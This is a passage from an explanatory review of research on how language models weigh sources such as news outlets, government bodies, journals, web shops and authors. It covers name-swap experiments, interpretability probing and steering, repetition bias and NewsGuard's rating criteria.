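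Post-training can matter as much as size. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Llama 8B come from the same pretrained model, which Meta trained into an ordinary assistant and DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model. Meta's version had a standard deviation of 19.0 when choosing between stories, and DeepSeek's had 4.1. DeepSeek's version still distinguished fairly clearly between the outlets when asked about them directly (a standard deviation of 21.3), so it apparently retained information about their reputations but used it much less when choosing between stories.

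### Three accounts of one event

Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real news. They collected 3,855 events from AllSides, whose roundups set a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about the same event side by side. They again asked each model to choose the article it would publish. They ran the test three ways, with the outlets' names hidden, shown, or swapped between articles, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

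When the models could see the outlets' names, most favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Other studies have found similar patterns. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, found that models cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most, and rarely cited the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. The pattern was clear in ChatGPT and Claude but less so in Gemini. The usual interpretation is that the models have a left-leaning bias, which suggests they prefer left-leaning journalism.

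When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models' choices moved noticeably with the names, and they picked right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. This suggests that a preference for left-leaning journalism doesn't fully explain the choices, because a model with that preference would have kept choosing the same articles. The text may still have had some effect, since the researchers describe the names as adding to a skew against right-leaning articles rather than as its only cause.

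An earlier study reached the same conclusion with a different task. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024. Each question came with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and the model had to write an answer that cited them. In a check of 50 questions, human judges usually found the two articles equally relevant. The researchers measured the lean of the citations as

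(left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

GPT-4o scored 9.15%, meaning that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one. The other models' splits ranged from 52/48 to 55/45. Dai and colleagues removed or swapped the outlets' names and found that the preference for left-leaning articles came from the names, not the content. The models also identified an article's political leaning almost perfectly from the outlet's name but poorly from the text, which makes the text an unlikely cause of the preference.

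The usual reading is wrong about what the models respond to, but it could still be right that they favor the left. Readers see fewer right-leaning outlets whether a model prefers left-leaning articles or prefers outlets that happen to be left-leaning. These experiments also can't separate accuracy from politics as the reason a model prefers the New York Times to Breitbart, because the groups of outlets differed in both. Khan and colleagues' left-leaning group included the Associated Press, NPR and Bloomberg, while their right-leaning group included Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. A fairer test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records for accuracy. The audits of stated ratings came closer to this by comparing models' ratings with expert ratings, and some left lean remained.

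### What the corpora don't explain

Models presumably learn outlets' reputations from text, so Khan and colleagues counted the documents in ten widely used pretraining corpora that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts for each outlet didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

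This rules out only a crude explanation, because a document that accuses Fox News of abandoning journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises the BBC for upholding them. A better count would separate praise from criticism. The ten corpora were also stand-ins for the models' actual training data, which the developers haven't published. The researchers don't claim to know whether the preferences come from pretraining or post-training, though results from the two Llama models suggest that post-training at least changes how strong the preferences are.

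### Telling the model to ignore the name

Khan and colleagues also tried instructing the model not to be swayed by preconceived notions about certain sources and to focus only on whether the article was well rounded and backed up its claims. This did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. Dai and colleagues similarly found that simple instructions against bias made it worse.

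One possible reason is that the instruction left the models with no other basis for choosing. The articles on AllSides mostly come from professional newsrooms, so a model told to judge quality alone has three competent articles, none clearly better than the others. The models may also have taken "quality" to include what they inferred about the reporting from the outlet's name. Neither explanation has direct support, but an experiment with clearer differences between articles had a very different result.

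### Eight mastheads on a page image

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested models that accept images as well as text. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open one. They made pictures of news pages from six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, and put the masthead of one of eight outlets at the top. For each page they asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Log-odds convert to a probability by

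probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The last column of the table gives Media Bias/Fact Check's score for factual reporting, where 0 is the best.

| Masthead | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" | MBFC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 98.0% | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 81% | 7.1 |
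| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 74% | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 34% | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 1.0% | 8.0 |

The articles were the same for every outlet, so nearly all of this range comes from the masthead. A little comes from the layout, because the top four outlets appeared on a broadsheet-style page and the bottom four on a tabloid-style one. With a generic masthead, the two layouts differed by only 0.76.

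The probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the question. The log-odds in the table span 10.91, but four other wordings gave ranges between 3.3 and 4.6. The probabilities also depend on how the page identifies the outlet. When the page showed only a logo, the Daily Mail fell to 47% and the National Enquirer rose to 25%.

The model's order matched MBFC's with a rank correlation of 0.88, but with only eight outlets the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Liao and Cao also chose four highly rated outlets and four poorly rated ones, which makes a high correlation easy to get. A model that could tell the two groups apart but ordered the outlets within each group at random would average 0.76.

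Most of the disagreement comes from two British tabloids. MBFC rates the Daily Mail below both the Mirror and the Sun, but the model ranked it above them and gave it an 81% chance of being credible. MBFC rates the Sun highest of the bottom four, but the model ranked it third among them. Perhaps the model is responding to the Mail's fame or its more serious tone, though the experiment doesn't test this.

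### Finding the effect inside the network

Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes its input in 28 steps called layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Liao and Cao used three methods to find out at which layers the outlet's name affects the answer.

Probing applies a simple classifier to a layer's numbers, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did to look for traces of a definition's label. In the outlet study, a probe separated trusted from distrusted outlets perfectly at every layer, even the first. But probes could also learn labels that the researchers had assigned to the outlets at random, so this result showed only that the names were recognisable. The researchers then set a harder test, predicting the credibility score of an outlet the probe hadn't trained on. The probe did best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores.

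A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also used activation patching, which copies numbers from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a Daily Mail page and saved one layer's numbers at the last token, the position from which the model gives its answer. Then they ran it on the same article under the National Enquirer's masthead and put the saved numbers in place of the new ones. If that layer carries the outlet's effect, the Enquirer's score should move towards the Mail's:

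share transferred = (Enquirer's score after the copy − Enquirer's score) ÷ (Mail's score − Enquirer's score)

| Layer | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share transferred | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The effect appears at layers 19 to 21. Given the scores in the table of outlets, a transfer of 0.85 would raise the Enquirer's chance of a "yes" from 1% to about 64%. InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family, showed the same jump about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

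Liao and Cao say that the model forms its credibility judgment at these layers. A more cautious reading is that the judgment reaches the last token, where the model produces its answer, at these layers. Information about the Daily Mail could sit in earlier layers, at the positions that process the masthead, and patching the last token alone wouldn't reveal it.

The third method, steering, means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to a layer while the model runs and observing how the answer changes. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to break layer 20's numbers into thousands of recurring patterns. One of these was active for the Enquirer, the Sun and the Mirror. Adding it while the model read New York Times pages lowered the newspaper's score by 3.63, which is strong evidence that the model uses this pattern rather than merely containing it.

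### When the masthead and the article disagree

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, while the red-flag version used anonymous sources and sensational language. The table gives the average scores as probabilities of "yes".

| | Well-sourced article | Red-flag article |
|---|---|---|
| Four trusted outlets | 99% | 83% |
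| Four distrusted outlets | 27% | 1.5% |

The article with red flags scored far higher under a trusted outlet's name than the well-sourced article did under a distrusted one. Overall, the outlet's name had 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing. The researchers call this an override and found that the name outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models they tested. A web address had a similar effect in four of the seven. A famous journalist's byline had little effect.

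However, the researchers had asked whether the page came from a credible news source, and the New York Times remains one even if it publishes one badly sourced article. A model that answered "yes" may have been right. The researchers also asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures. The model's answers then depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet, so it could read the evidence when asked about it.

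To reduce the override, the researchers steered the model away from credibility on the trusted outlets' pages. On red-flag articles, this cut the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44 log-odds, and the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the sourcing. The probability of "yes" for a red-flag article under a trusted outlet's name fell from 83% to 32%. But steering worked by making good outlets look less credible. It did not help the well-sourced article in a tabloid, and someone had to decide beforehand which outlets to steer.

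A plain instruction to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the gap by 89%. The opposite happened with the AllSides articles. The models and tasks were different, but the more important difference is probably that these articles varied clearly in their sourcing, so the model could use that instead of the outlet's name. The instruction may have worked too well, since the model then gave red-flag articles from trusted outlets a probability of about 0.1%.

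### Agents that search for themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the articles. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let the models search the live web instead. They tested 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The model wrote its own search query, saw up to ten results with their web addresses, and selected the ones worth showing to the user. This set-up is closer to how assistants find sources in practice, though the results may not carry over to news.

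Real results differ in quality, so the researchers had another model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where it came from. They compared only results that met the same requirements, and rotated the list so that each result appeared in every position. Every model still preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com and six avoided Expedia.

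The researchers also compared pairs of results in which one met one more requirement than the other. When the better result came from a disfavoured site and the worse one from a favoured site, the models picked the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and types of request). When the sites were swapped, they picked the worse one only 2% of the time. When both sites were neutral, they did so 19% of the time. These figures include only cases where the model picked exactly one of the two results.

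Some of the choices behind the 68% were probably right. On the shopping requests, the common sites that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. A YouTube video can meet every listed requirement by showing exactly the lamp a user described, but the user can't buy the lamp from the video.

Swapping the labels gives cleaner evidence that the site's name has its own effect. The researchers took pairs of results that met the same requirements, removed the sites' names from the text and exchanged the web addresses. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the product with the favoured site's address 63% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 82% of the time. Each product appeared equally often with each address, so a model that ignored the address would have chosen the favoured site's product 50% of the time. The effect was smaller for academic papers, at 54% to 61%.

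### Two causes and several remedies

Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why models rely on the site's name. One is that training rewards it. If the better product in the training examples usually comes from one shop, a model can learn to choose the shop instead of comparing the products. To test this, the researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which the better one came from a particular invented shop, such as Kelto, 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products met the same requirements. When the better product came from that shop only 20% of the time in training, the models chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

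This resembles the earlier experiments in which a label's record affected how much a model learned from it, but here the models learned from post-training on choices. The result also suggests that training can reduce such preferences. The same models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. After training in which each shop had the better product equally often, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

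The other suggested cause is missing information. In one example, the user wanted a shirt for under $50, but neither of the two results gave a price. The model picked the Walmart result over the eBay one, reasoning that Walmart's prices are typically low. The researchers tested whether three changes could weaken such assumptions. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured shop's product with no changes and with each change on its own.

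| Model | Nothing changed | Same price added to both products | Told that the address has nothing to do with price | Told that the disfavoured shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Adding the price reduced the preference most in the two small models. For the others, a missing price explains only a little of the preference. Telling the models that the address was irrelevant had almost no effect, much like the instruction in the AllSides experiment. Praising the disfavoured shop worked better on the newer models, but it replaced one assumption with another that might be false. A developer would also have to know which shop the model disfavours.

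Balanced training worked best, though the researchers tried it only on small models. However, a model trained to ignore the site could not use it as a clue when a listing leaves something out. Among the most common sites, those the models preferred also tended to have results that met more of the users' requirements, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78 across the three types of request.

### When the name is good evidence

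An outlet's name can be good evidence of whether a story is true, even when the text is identical. A reader can't tell from a paragraph whether the reporter called a second witness, but some newspapers require that and others don't. Suppose 90% of one paper's anonymous scoops turn out to be true, compared with 60% of another's. If both print the same scoop in the same words, someone who reads it in the first paper should be 90% confident that it's true, and someone who reads it in the second should be 60% confident.

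As with TechNews and BusinessNews, a model that has to pick one report should always pick the one from the more reliable outlet, so the win rates in these experiments can't show on their own that a model trusts outlets too much. Swapping the outlets' names can't show this either, because it gives the models false labels, which would mislead anyone who trusts labels.

A better test compares the model's confidence with the outlets' records. The range from the New York Times to the National Enquirer was 10.91 log-odds, so the odds of "yes" were about 55,000 times higher for one than for the other. A source that is right 99% of the time differs from one that is right half the time by only 4.6 log-odds. The model would be far too confident if it applied the full 10.91 to individual claims, but the question was about the outlets, and nobody has measured the range for their claims.

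A source's name stops being useful once the reader can directly check what the name hinted at. If the price is in the listing, Walmart's reputation for low prices doesn't matter. Models sometimes handle this well. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested a model on wrong answers, telling it either that it had written them itself or that another assistant had. The model rated the answers labelled as its own slightly more reliable, by 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, but it corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Models handled Pradhan and Goley's careful-sounding analyst badly, since they could have checked the impossible statistics.

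A model can also count an outlet's reputation twice. It might read a neutral article as slanted because Fox News published it, then mark the article down both for the slant and for coming from Fox News. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to label thousands of articles as left, centre or right, with and without an outlet's name. Adding the name moved the labels towards the outlet's known leaning, and the effect was largest for articles without a strong slant of their own. It was also larger in bigger models than in smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, and larger in assistants than in the pretrained models they came from.

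Whether the name is relevant also depends on the task. A reader checking if a bridge has closed needs the most accurate outlet, but one who wants to know how conservatives see a court ruling needs a conservative outlet. A model that chooses the Associated Press over the *National Review* for the second reader hasn't answered their question.

Finally, the name is good evidence only if it is genuine, which it wasn't in the fake *Le Point* video. Even the names of invented outlets can affect a model's judgement. Park and Kim made up outlets by combining parts of real names, and the right-wing-sounding ones moved Qwen2.5 72B's labels almost half of the distance from centre to right. Models can also favour a genuine outlet less when given its social media handle instead of its name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when Khan and colleagues gave its name,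 but in only 53% when they gave its X handle, @apfactcheck.

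## Institutions, journals and experts

Real outlets differ in politics, fame and accuracy, so experiments with them can't show how a model treats newspapers as a kind of source. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing sources. A typical government agency was called the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". Newspapers combined common American titles with fictional place names, and social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. Private individuals had common American names not shared by anyone with a Wikipedia page.

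The 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables described 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things. With no sources shown, the models chose the altered detail about as often as the original, so neither version looked more plausible.

### Government first, then newspapers

Many models favour a table for its position, so the researchers had to measure each preference twice, with the tables in both orders. A preference is the number of percentage points an answer gains when the sources are named. Suppose a model gives 60% to the answer from whichever table comes first. Naming the sources raises the registry's answer from 60% to 75% when its table is first, a gain of 15 points, and from 40% to 50% when its table is second, a gain of 10. The preference for the registry is the average, 12.5 points.

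Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models preferred government and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking also put institutions above individuals, with government first. Each model's preferences were consistent, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals.

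The models' preference for government agencies may not be deference to the state, because the researchers matched each agency to the subject of the table. A civil registry officially records dates of birth, so anyone should believe it about them over a newspaper, let alone a social media account like @GrantedMortal7505. The experiment doesn't show that the models would trust a ministry's account of its own performance over a newspaper's.

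The researchers then added a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the right answer when no sources are shown, because nothing favours either table. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a probability of only 1.5%, and most of the other models gave it less than 50%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%, which fell to 45.8% once the sources appeared. The order of trust stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models.

### Circulation, titles and age

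All the models preferred newspapers with a large circulation and social media users with many followers. To test whether the models were just responding to large numbers, the researchers replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. The models were therefore treating popularity as a sign of reliability, although popularity is a poor guide to the reliability of real news sites.

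Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly preferred people with academic titles, older people and women. In studies the researchers cite, people found men more credible. The weak effect of titles makes sense because "Prof. Evan Mason" doesn't specify a subject. A professor of an unknown field has no special knowledge of how many people a building holds, so the title is little reason to believe him over Mr. Jared Baker.

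A side experiment attributed one table to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant". The smaller models tended to favor the assistant's table and the larger ones the user's, except in the Gemma family, where every model favored the user's.

### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues tested how easily repetition overturns this order by strengthening a social media user's claim against a government agency's in three ways. The preference shifted by an average of 34 points when two users each had a copy of the same table, 30 when one user's table appeared twice, and only 6 when a single table carried two users' names. The second user therefore added about 4 points to the effect of repetition alone. Repeating a table with no source had a similar effect.

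People have the same weakness. A statement seems more accurate to someone who has seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

Further training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw each conflict without repetition. The other, the student, learned to give the teacher's answers even when one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised

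0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term stops the student from losing its source preferences, and the second teaches it to disregard the repeated table.

The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, but the researchers tested the student on government agencies and social media users. They also gave it a prompt about credibility.

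| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against a social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The first row gives the researchers' main result, a 79.2% cut in repetition bias that keeps 72.5% of the original preference. In the second row, the original model barely preferred a government source to a social media user, which helps explain why repetition overturned the preference so easily.

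The method treats the model's existing preferences as correct, so it would preserve a mistaken preference just as well. Training could also stop the model from giving independent witnesses extra weight, which the experiment didn't test.

### When the only source is a bad one

In all these conflicts, the model had a better source available, but *The SMeL Test*, by Ahdritz and Kleiman, also covers cases where there is none. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. The models received such documents along with some irrelevant web pages and instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources.

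In the first task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the model was supposed to say "I don't know". In the second, a good source and a bad one gave slightly different figures. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from one good and one bad source, and failed if it used a fact found only in the bad one. The table gives the failure rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if any, was Britannica.

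| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction only | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary from both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica over a short story. But when it had only the story, it gave the story's figure for an agency's budget 99.8% of the time. The model could evidently rank the two sources, but it had no minimum standard of reliability for using one. Most of the experiments so far make a model choose between two sources, so they can't reveal this problem.

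Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning shows how claims from a bad source can get into a summary. While planning a summary, the model classified a fan fiction page as creative writing rather than a factual source. It then drafted a vague sentence about grants for local projects, which only the fan fiction had mentioned. The final version named the grant programme.

Some failures are more defensible. In a test based on real news articles, the researchers edited a Reuters report and an article from an unreliable site so that they disagreed about a trivial detail, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini often answered "I don't know" while explaining that the Reuters report was more trustworthy. The researchers counted this as an error, though declining to answer does little harm when the detail is trivial.

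All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The ones that reason step by step did far better on contradictions, so current models may do better too. But reasoning barely helped o3 and o4-mini when they had only one source.

### The journal above the abstract

Researchers who use a chatbot to find papers are also asking it to judge sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested this with 50 journals and conferences, the ten with the highest h5-index in each of five fields. (A journal's h5-index is the largest number h such that h of its articles from the past five years have at least h citations each.) Models were shown two paraphrases of a recent paper's title and abstract, each with a different journal's name on it, and chose one for a seminar.

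The models' choices depended on the paper's subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the paper was about medicine and 19% when it was about computer vision. Models also preferred the main computational linguistics conference for papers on language and the main computer vision conference for papers on images. Trust in a specialist source should vary by subject in this way, which a single reliability score for each source would not allow.

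The exceptions included *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour*, which ranked highly in every field, as is reasonable for journals that cover many subjects. But *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above the main machine translation workshop for papers on computational linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased toward prestige or may lack information about some of the venues.

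The researchers then hid the names and showed only a credential. All the models favoured journals with a higher h5-index, both when comparing journals directly and when choosing between papers. They were much less consistent about news outlets' follower counts. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between stories. The effect of an outlet's age also depended on whether the researchers gave its founding year or the number of years since.

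All the models Schuster and colleagues tested preferred sources with more followers. However, they compared accounts with under 100 followers to accounts with at least 1,000, while many of Khan and colleagues' outlets were famous. A difference between two very large followings is probably weak evidence about either outlet.

### Swapping papers' credentials

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested several credentials together, on newer models. They wrote 250 computer science research questions and gave each model ten real papers per question, with titles, abstracts, venues, citation counts, and the authors' institutions and h-indices. (An author's h-index works like a journal's h5-index, but over a whole career.) The model had to recommend the paper that best addressed the question. The researchers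 then swapped the credentials of high-ranking and low-ranking papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged.

Swapping the papers' credentials changed 39.2% of the recommendations. Some would have changed anyway, because the models ran at their default settings, which involve some randomness. But randomness doesn't explain why the most prestigious papers were recommended less often when they carried poor credentials. These papers were 30% of the candidates, and they received 52.1% of the recommendations with prestigious credentials and 32.5% with poor ones.

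Adding prestige had much less effect than removing it. When the researchers gave middling papers elite credentials, models recommended those papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended them slightly less often than chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that the genuinely prestigious papers were still on the list.

In a pilot study with three small models, the venue was the strongest signal, followed by the authors' h-indices and then the citation count. The institution had almost no effect. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review one manuscript under 40 invented names and four institutions, and Jinadu and colleagues say affiliation drove the model's scores. The two results could both hold if an institution's name matters only when a model has few other credentials to go on, such as where a paper appeared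 and how often others cite its authors.

Jinadu and colleagues count any change after the swap as bias, because the user asked for the most relevant paper, not the most prestigious. That seems right, since a title and abstract show relevance fairly well. Counting any change as bias would be less fair if the user had asked which paper's results to believe. An abstract rarely shows whether an experiment was sound, and publication at a selective conference means reviewers have at least looked at the work.

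The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore authors' fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The table shows how often the swap changed the recommendation.

| Model | Neutral instruction | Told to ignore those credentials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49.0% | 42.5% |
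| Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 65.2% |

The swap affected the three newest models least, but the instruction increased its effect on them. This increase is statistically significant only for the three models together. According to the researchers' summary, the instruction's list of things to ignore does not include the venue. Perhaps the models relied more on the venue once they were told to ignore the other things, but nobody has tested this.

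A stronger instruction to judge only the abstract helped all eight models. On average, it reduced changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so someone who checked for bias by reading the explanations would have greatly overestimated how well the instruction worked.

### Which scholars and papers models name

Without a list of candidates, a model has to supply the names itself. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for lists of physicists three times a day for a month. Some requests were for the most influential physicists, and others were for experts from a particular subfield, period or career stage. They checked the answers against the American Physical Society's publication records.

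Most of the recommended people were real physicists, but the lists favoured senior and highly cited ones. Scholars based in the United States made up about 30% of the authors in the records but over half of the recommendations. The lists also included too many white scholars and too few Asian ones, judging by their names.

Highly cited physicists are a good answer to a request for the most influential ones, so not all of this is bias. The models failed more clearly when the user specified a subfield, a period or a career stage. They were less accurate and still leaned towards senior scholars, so they would have poorly served someone looking for an early-career reviewer.

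Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a follow-up also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models and gave the Gemini ones web search. Search generally made the lists more accurate, but also less diverse and less representative of the field. Asking for more diversity made the lists more varied but less factual. The user's apparent location also affected the results. In a third study in the series, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) found that prompts mentioning South Africa produced less factual lists, while prompts mentioning Japan produced very factual ones, dominated by highly productive scholars.

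Models also favour papers that are already highly cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) asked models to suggest references from memory for papers at four leading AI conferences. All the papers had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised their reference lists. Human authors favour well-cited work too, but the models did so more. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), the models also preferred recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues.

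The pattern persists in newer models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked the references that ten models suggested in four fields. Among the references that existed, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. Comparing them with typical papers exaggerates the models' bias, because human authors also favor highly cited papers. Algaba and colleagues' comparison with real reference lists is fairer.

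These results may reflect memory more than trust. A famous paper's title appears thousands of times in the training data, so a model can reproduce it correctly, while an obscure paper's title may appear only once or twice. The two models whose real references had the lowest median citation counts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also invented the most references, as one would expect if models make more mistakes when they try to recall less famous papers. When Jinadu and colleagues gave the models the papers, so that memory mattered less, citation counts had only a modest effect.

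Researchers who find papers through chatbots will cite the ones that are already famous, which makes those papers more famous and gives the next generation of models more text about them.

### The author's nationality

A model can also judge a text differently depending on who supposedly wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with the same statements when given no author and when told that another language model or a person of a particular nationality had written them.

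All four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". The effect was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by 6.18% on average and by 24.43% for statements on politics and international relations.

Judging a statement by its author's nationality is different from preferring a registry to a username. The models were given the whole statement, and the author's nationality doesn't change whether an argument makes sense. Nationality might be a clue to whether an unsupported factual claim came from state media, but "a person from China" could also be a critic of the government.

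The result is especially odd because another DeepSeek model gave the most favourable answers about China in the audits of Chinese state media. The two findings needn't conflict, because much of the official text in training data doesn't show its source, while these statements were labelled "China".

### When official status is weak evidence

Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the order of trust they found. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that companies can lobby and capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups can be more credible than an institution about their own treatment. They also mention a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A rule of trusting newspapers over individuals would have given the wrong answer there, because it leaves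 out what Oppenheimer knew and who controlled *Pravda*.

Official bodies also change their advice. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergies to withhold peanuts until age three. A large trial later found that eating peanuts early greatly reduced the risk of peanut allergy, and in 2017 guidelines sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases advised giving them to the highest-risk babies at four to six months. Both recommendations came from respected medical bodies, so a model that considers only the kind of source has no basis for preferring the newer one. It also needs the date and, ideally, the reason for the change.

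Training doesn't make it easy for a model to discard outdated advice. Developers often remove dates from the corpus, and parenting websites repeated the older advice for years. If repetition can outweigh a government source within a single prompt, it may also do so in training. The SMeL Test covers only sources that were never trustworthy, and predicts that discarding outdated information would be harder.

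Official bodies sometimes disagree. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. Neither agency clearly outranks the other, and ranking them wouldn't explain the disagreement. They disagreed partly because the first agency considered studies of commercial weedkillers containing glyphosate, while the second assessed glyphosate alone. A chatbot would help a gardener more by explaining this than by picking the agency it trusted more.

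## NewsGuard's ratings and the dispute with the US government

A developer that doesn't want to rely on how a model learned to judge sources in training can buy ratings from a company such as NewsGuard, the best-known seller. Two journalists, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, founded NewsGuard in 2018, and by February 2026 it had rated 12,765 websites and about 26,000 other news sources, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The complaint began NewsGuard's lawsuit against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. The FTC had demanded NewsGuard's records and restricted how the world's largest advertising group could use ratings like NewsGuard's.

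### Nine criteria and 100 points

NewsGuard's journalists judge each site on nine criteria, which NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out in detail. The table gives one way to fail each.

| Criterion | Points | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Stating as fact what abundant scientific evidence contradicts |
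| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Relying mostly on anonymous sources without explaining how they know |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | Publishing no corrections for a year |
| Handles news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Choosing one-sided stories without disclosing a point of view |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Frequently running headlines that don't match the articles |
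| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Naming the owner only in a copyright notice |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 | Labelling paid articles "From Our Partners" |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | Naming no editor |
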